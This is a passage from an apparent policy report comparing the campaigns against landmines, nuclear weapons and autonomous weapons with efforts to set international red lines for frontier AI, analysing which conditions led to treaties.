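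Ties to the state, however, help participants carry messages. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash, and their official connections helped their ideas reach Khrushchev. Participants can also show what their government would reject. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported sharing reports of safety incidents, but warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.

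Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer because outsiders cannot check claims about private conversations. Organisers do publish some results, including the glossary, the IDAIS statements with their signatories, and Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), which covers four meetings with European experts. These show what the participants agreed on, but not whom they briefed afterwards or whether anyone acted on the results. Organisers could publish the dates of official briefings after a year or two without revealing what anyone said. Otherwise, outsiders may have to wait for government archives, as the historians of Pugwash did.

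## What earlier arms campaigns show about non-governmental networks

The Pugwash scientists worked quietly through officials, but three other networks have campaigned in public since 1992 for treaties on landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. The landmine campaign won a treaty that changed what most armies do. The nuclear campaign won a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined, and negotiations for a treaty on autonomous weapons have not yet begun. All three campaigns asked governments to rule something out completely, as the red lines campaign now does for AI.

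### Landmines

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. By 1997 it had more than 1,000 member groups. People often step on anti-personnel mines years after a war has ended, so the campaign could bring survivors and surgeons to meet diplomats. It also had help in disputing the military case for mines. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, reviewed 26 conflicts and found little sign that mines had affected the outcome. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, told President Clinton that the armed forces could do without mines.

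The campaign first sought a landmine ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 those members agreed only on tighter rules for using mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. A core group that included Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa organised the talks, and Austria wrote the first draft. At the final session in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could outvote objectors. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in South Korea, did not get it, and stayed out. In December, 122 states signed.

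There is unusually good evidence that the campaign influenced the treaty. Campaigners attended the negotiations in Oslo, and the treaty's preamble names their campaign. No country had banned the mines when the campaign began, and Belgium became the first in 1995. Axworthy had his own reasons for wanting a diplomatic success, but he would have had much less support if the campaign had not already persuaded dozens of governments.

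The campaign then took on monitoring, and its *Landmine Monitor* has reported each year since 1999 on who uses, makes and stores mines. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013. In the years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the *Monitor* usually confirmed new use by no more than three governments a year. The United States never joined the treaty, but it too had almost stopped using mines.

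That record has since worsened. Casualties passed 6,000 in 2024, and late that year the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw. Most of the more than 160 states that had joined remain. But the five that left had given up mines when they did not expect to need them, and they changed their minds when they felt threatened.

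### Nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons started in Australia in 2007 and had more than 450 partner organisations ten years later. Like the landmine campaign before it, it treated a weapon as a humanitarian problem. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to hospitals, food supplies and the climate. Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests spoke at these conferences. Austria then got 127 governments to support a pledge to fill the gap in the law on nuclear weapons.

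In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the conference could decide by majority vote. On 7 July 2017 it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, cast the vote against.

The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any NATO member. By late 2025 the treaty had 74 members.

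Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons see it as a way to make the weapons shameful, though this could take decades. They point to banks and pension funds that no longer invest in companies making them. Critics answer that shame works only on governments that have to listen to campaigners, so the treaty puts more pressure on Britain and France than on Russia or North Korea. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and nothing suggests that any has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

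### Autonomous weapons

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The coalition Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013. It has more than 250 member organisations, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder of both this coalition and the landmine campaign. Governments took up the issue within months. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) noted that talks began in the Human Rights Council and have continued in the CCW since 2013.

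Progress then became very slow. The ICRC called the results of the CCW's 2021 review conference "missed opportunities". In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement at the General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022) as a sign that governments could break out of their usual groups.

Since 2023 supporters have also used the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year:

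- **2023:** 164 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to the United Nations. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained.
- **2024:** 161 in favour, 3 against and 13 abstaining. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.
- **2025:** 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).
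- **2026:** 163 in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities are huge, but the first three resolutions did not start treaty negotiations. The first called for governments' views and a report, the second arranged informal talks in New York, and the third urged the CCW to finish its preparatory work. Voting for more discussion commits a government to about as little as signing the New Delhi Declaration did.

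### The review conference of November 2026

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons agreed by the end of 2026. In August, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called the coming review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons "the clearest path available" to such rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

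When the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) were asking it to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the proposal over the week:

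1. At first it was a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, alternatives had appeared for its main words. Governments might "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and the result might be an "instrument" instead of a protocol.
3. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
4. At about two on Saturday morning it was an instrument of unspecified legal force, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
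5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's president confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed in Shenzhen two days earlier to keep humans involved in military decisions. The United States was evidently more willing to agree on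 this principle with one rival than to accept a binding rule from 128 states.

The UN's disarmament chief said the result could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is a small step forward, because in 2023 the same governments agreed only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and now they will write the instrument itself, though any of them can still block it at the end. After thirteen years, the campaign has put its issue firmly on the agenda and some of its ideas into working texts. But no government has taken on a binding duty through the CCW as a result, and campaigners say armies have already used drones that choose their own targets.

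### Why some causes spread and others do not

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes a "boomerang" pattern in campaigns by non-governmental networks. A group whose own government ignores it gives information to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the first government. Argentine human rights groups did this under the military dictatorship of the 1970s, and the United States cut military aid. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and campaigners can explain briefly and clearly who caused it. The target also has to want something that the outsiders can withhold.

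Martha Finnemore and Sikkink explain how a new norm spreads in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, committed individuals and groups persuade some governments. Once enough have accepted the norm, others follow quickly because they want to belong or to avoid criticism. Finally, people take it for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the turning point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. The campaign against landmines fits this pattern well. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and twice as many signed a treaty banning them seven months later.

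The nuclear ban has 74 members, and Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters, just over half of the UN's 193 members. Both figures exceed a third of the membership, which is 64, yet neither cause has won over the countries with the most advanced weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink add that the early supporters must include some "critical states", without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, backed the landmine ban by mid-1997, but no nuclear-armed state has backed the nuclear ban. The number of supporters is therefore a poor guide to whether a norm will change anything.

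Charli Carpenter studied an earlier stage, at which most causes fail. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter argues that a few central organisations largely decide which problems a whole network takes up. Smaller groups watch what these hubs do, and donors and journalists treat an issue as serious once a hub adopts it. For a related article, *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues held focus groups with 43 senior staff from human security organisations. The staff chose issues partly by how many people were suffering, but also considered whether an issue fell within another organisation's area of work and whether it fitted their existing causes.

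The campaign against autonomous weapons is one of Carpenter's cases. A small committee of academics had been calling for limits since 2009 with little success. In late 2012 Human Rights Watch took up the cause, and about a year later the CCW put the issue on its programme. The order of events fits the theory, but drones were also in the news by then, which may have made both Human Rights Watch and the diplomats more receptive.

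The red lines campaign is unusual on this measure. Nobel laureates and former presidents support it, but specialist AI organisations run it, rather than the big humanitarian and human rights organisations. For that reason, the endorsement by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in September 2026 may matter more than another hundred signatures would.

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018), a larger study by Jonas Tallberg, Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues, examined what makes groups influential once they are involved. The researchers surveyed more than 400 NGOs active in five international organisations and interviewed officials as a check. They compared four explanations for influence: trading useful information for access to officials, having money and staff, forming alliances with other groups, and stirring up public opinion. Trading information for access explained the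 results best.

The groups reported their own influence and may have exaggerated it, and groups that had given up were unlikely to answer. If the finding is right, though, it is a problem for campaigns on frontier AI. The most useful information is about what unreleased models can do, and companies hold nearly all of it. The summits also have no permanent staff whom a campaign could inform between meetings.

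### Five conditions for success

Five conditions recur in the three campaigns. The table adds frontier AI for comparison.

| Condition | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defined object | Yes | Yes | Partly: first agreed text in 2026 | No |
| Visible victims | Thousands each year | Survivors of 1945 and of tests | Few known cases | Few so far |
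| Low military value | Yes, for most states before 2022 | No | No | No |
| A group of leading states | Canada, Norway, Austria and others | Austria, Mexico, Ireland and others | Seven states in 2026 | Finland, Norway and others |
| A forum without vetoes | Talks outside the UN | General Assembly conference | No | Possible but unused |
| Result | Treaty, widely followed | Treaty without the states that matter most | No treaty | No treaty |

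The last two conditions seem to determine whether there is a treaty at all. The landmine and nuclear campaigns had both, while the campaign on autonomous weapons had leading states but worked mainly in a forum where Russia could remove wording it opposed. Military value seems to determine who joins. The 2025 withdrawals from the landmine treaty support this, since the mines did the same harm as before and only the five governments' assessment of their own danger had changed.

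Three cases cannot prove much, especially since the conditions come from the same campaigns they are meant to explain. A useful fourth case is the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The members of the CCW adopted it even though any of them could have vetoed it and there were almost no victims, since no army had used the weapons in battle on any scale. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the ban. But blinding lasers were easy to define, and armies did not much need them. A ban is therefore possible without victims or a veto-free forum if the weapon has little military value.

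### Frontier AI against each condition

The biggest difficulty with frontier AI is defining it. Any computing threshold that identifies the most capable models today will soon cover ordinary ones, whereas a weapon that counted as a landmine in 1997 still counts as one. Promises about AI are also harder to check. A government can destroy its stockpile of mines in front of witnesses, but nobody can prove that the last copy of a model's weights has been deleted.

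Campaigners could ask for a ban on something narrower than frontier AI. Rules that only a human may launch nuclear weapons, or that companies must screen DNA orders, are reasonably clear. A ban on systems that can copy themselves, which the red lines campaign gives as an example, would be much harder to define.

The risks that governments described at Bletchley Park also lack visible victims. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but a hacked company does not move people the way a child on crutches does. Chatbots have hurt people who can be named, including children, which may be why G7 leaders and dozens of other governments took up children's safety while leaving loss of control aside. Keck and Sikkink's work would predict that choice. Governments sometimes act before anyone is hurt, as they did with blinding lasers, but being blinded is much easier for most people to imagine than losing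 control of an AI system.

The condition on military value is the hardest to meet, because both Washington and Beijing expect AI to bring strategic advantages. Support in UN votes seems to fall quickly when a resolution comes close to states' most important weapons. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. On the same day, a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United States opposed both, although a year earlier it had voted for a resolution similar to the first.

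Some narrower limits look more promising. No government gains a military advantage when a commercial model teaches a novice to make a pathogen. Like the ban on blinding lasers, a ban on releasing such models would require the powers to give up only something they do not want. A cap on model capabilities would be closer to the nuclear ban.

Frontier AI does better on leading states. Norway and Canada, which did much for the landmine treaty, both signed the September call for mandatory testing. But 21 countries are only 11 per cent of the UN's members, well short of a third, and the critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China. Britain and France could partly serve as critical states on landmines because they had produced them. For frontier AI, hardly any country besides the United States and China has support that would count in the same way.

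Willing governments could change the forum more easily than the other conditions. The General Assembly can open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did on nuclear weapons in 2016, or states can start their own process, as Canada did on landmines. For this reason, Løvold and other campaigners now want to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW.

How much most countries could achieve through a treaty without the major powers depends on the danger. Each army that gives up landmines makes some fields safer, whatever the others do, so the landmine treaty saved many lives even without the United States, Russia and China. But if 160 countries that build no frontier models promised not to build dangerous ones, they would barely reduce the risk, because one developer outside the agreement could still cause a catastrophe. A treaty without the two leading AI powers might still set a standard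 for them to join later, but the nuclear ban suggests that they could ignore it for a long time.

### Where private companies change the comparison

Private companies made landmines too, but almost all the buyers were governments, so the market disappeared once governments stopped buying. Campaigners could also shame the suppliers fairly easily. In *Exposing the Source* (1997), Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies involved in making mines or their parts, and 17 of them promised to stop. One of the 17 was Motorola, and mine components were a trivial part of its business.

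Frontier models are the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their customers include hundreds of millions of people and most large companies, so no government can end demand by changing what its army buys. The companies also have far better access to heads of government than any landmine maker had, and findings by Tallberg and colleagues suggest that the information these companies hold will help them keep that access.

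Private ownership gives campaigners some openings they lacked with nuclear weapons. A company has investors, insurers and staff who can object or leave, and it needs permission to sell in other countries. Campaigners who fail to persuade Washington can take their case to Brussels, where the EU's rules already apply to American developers that want European customers. This is a version of Keck and Sikkink's boomerang, aimed more at companies than at the American government. It works only while the European market is worth more to a developer than the freedom to ignore the rules, and it gives outsiders little influence over a laboratory that sells mainly in China or to its own country's armed forces.
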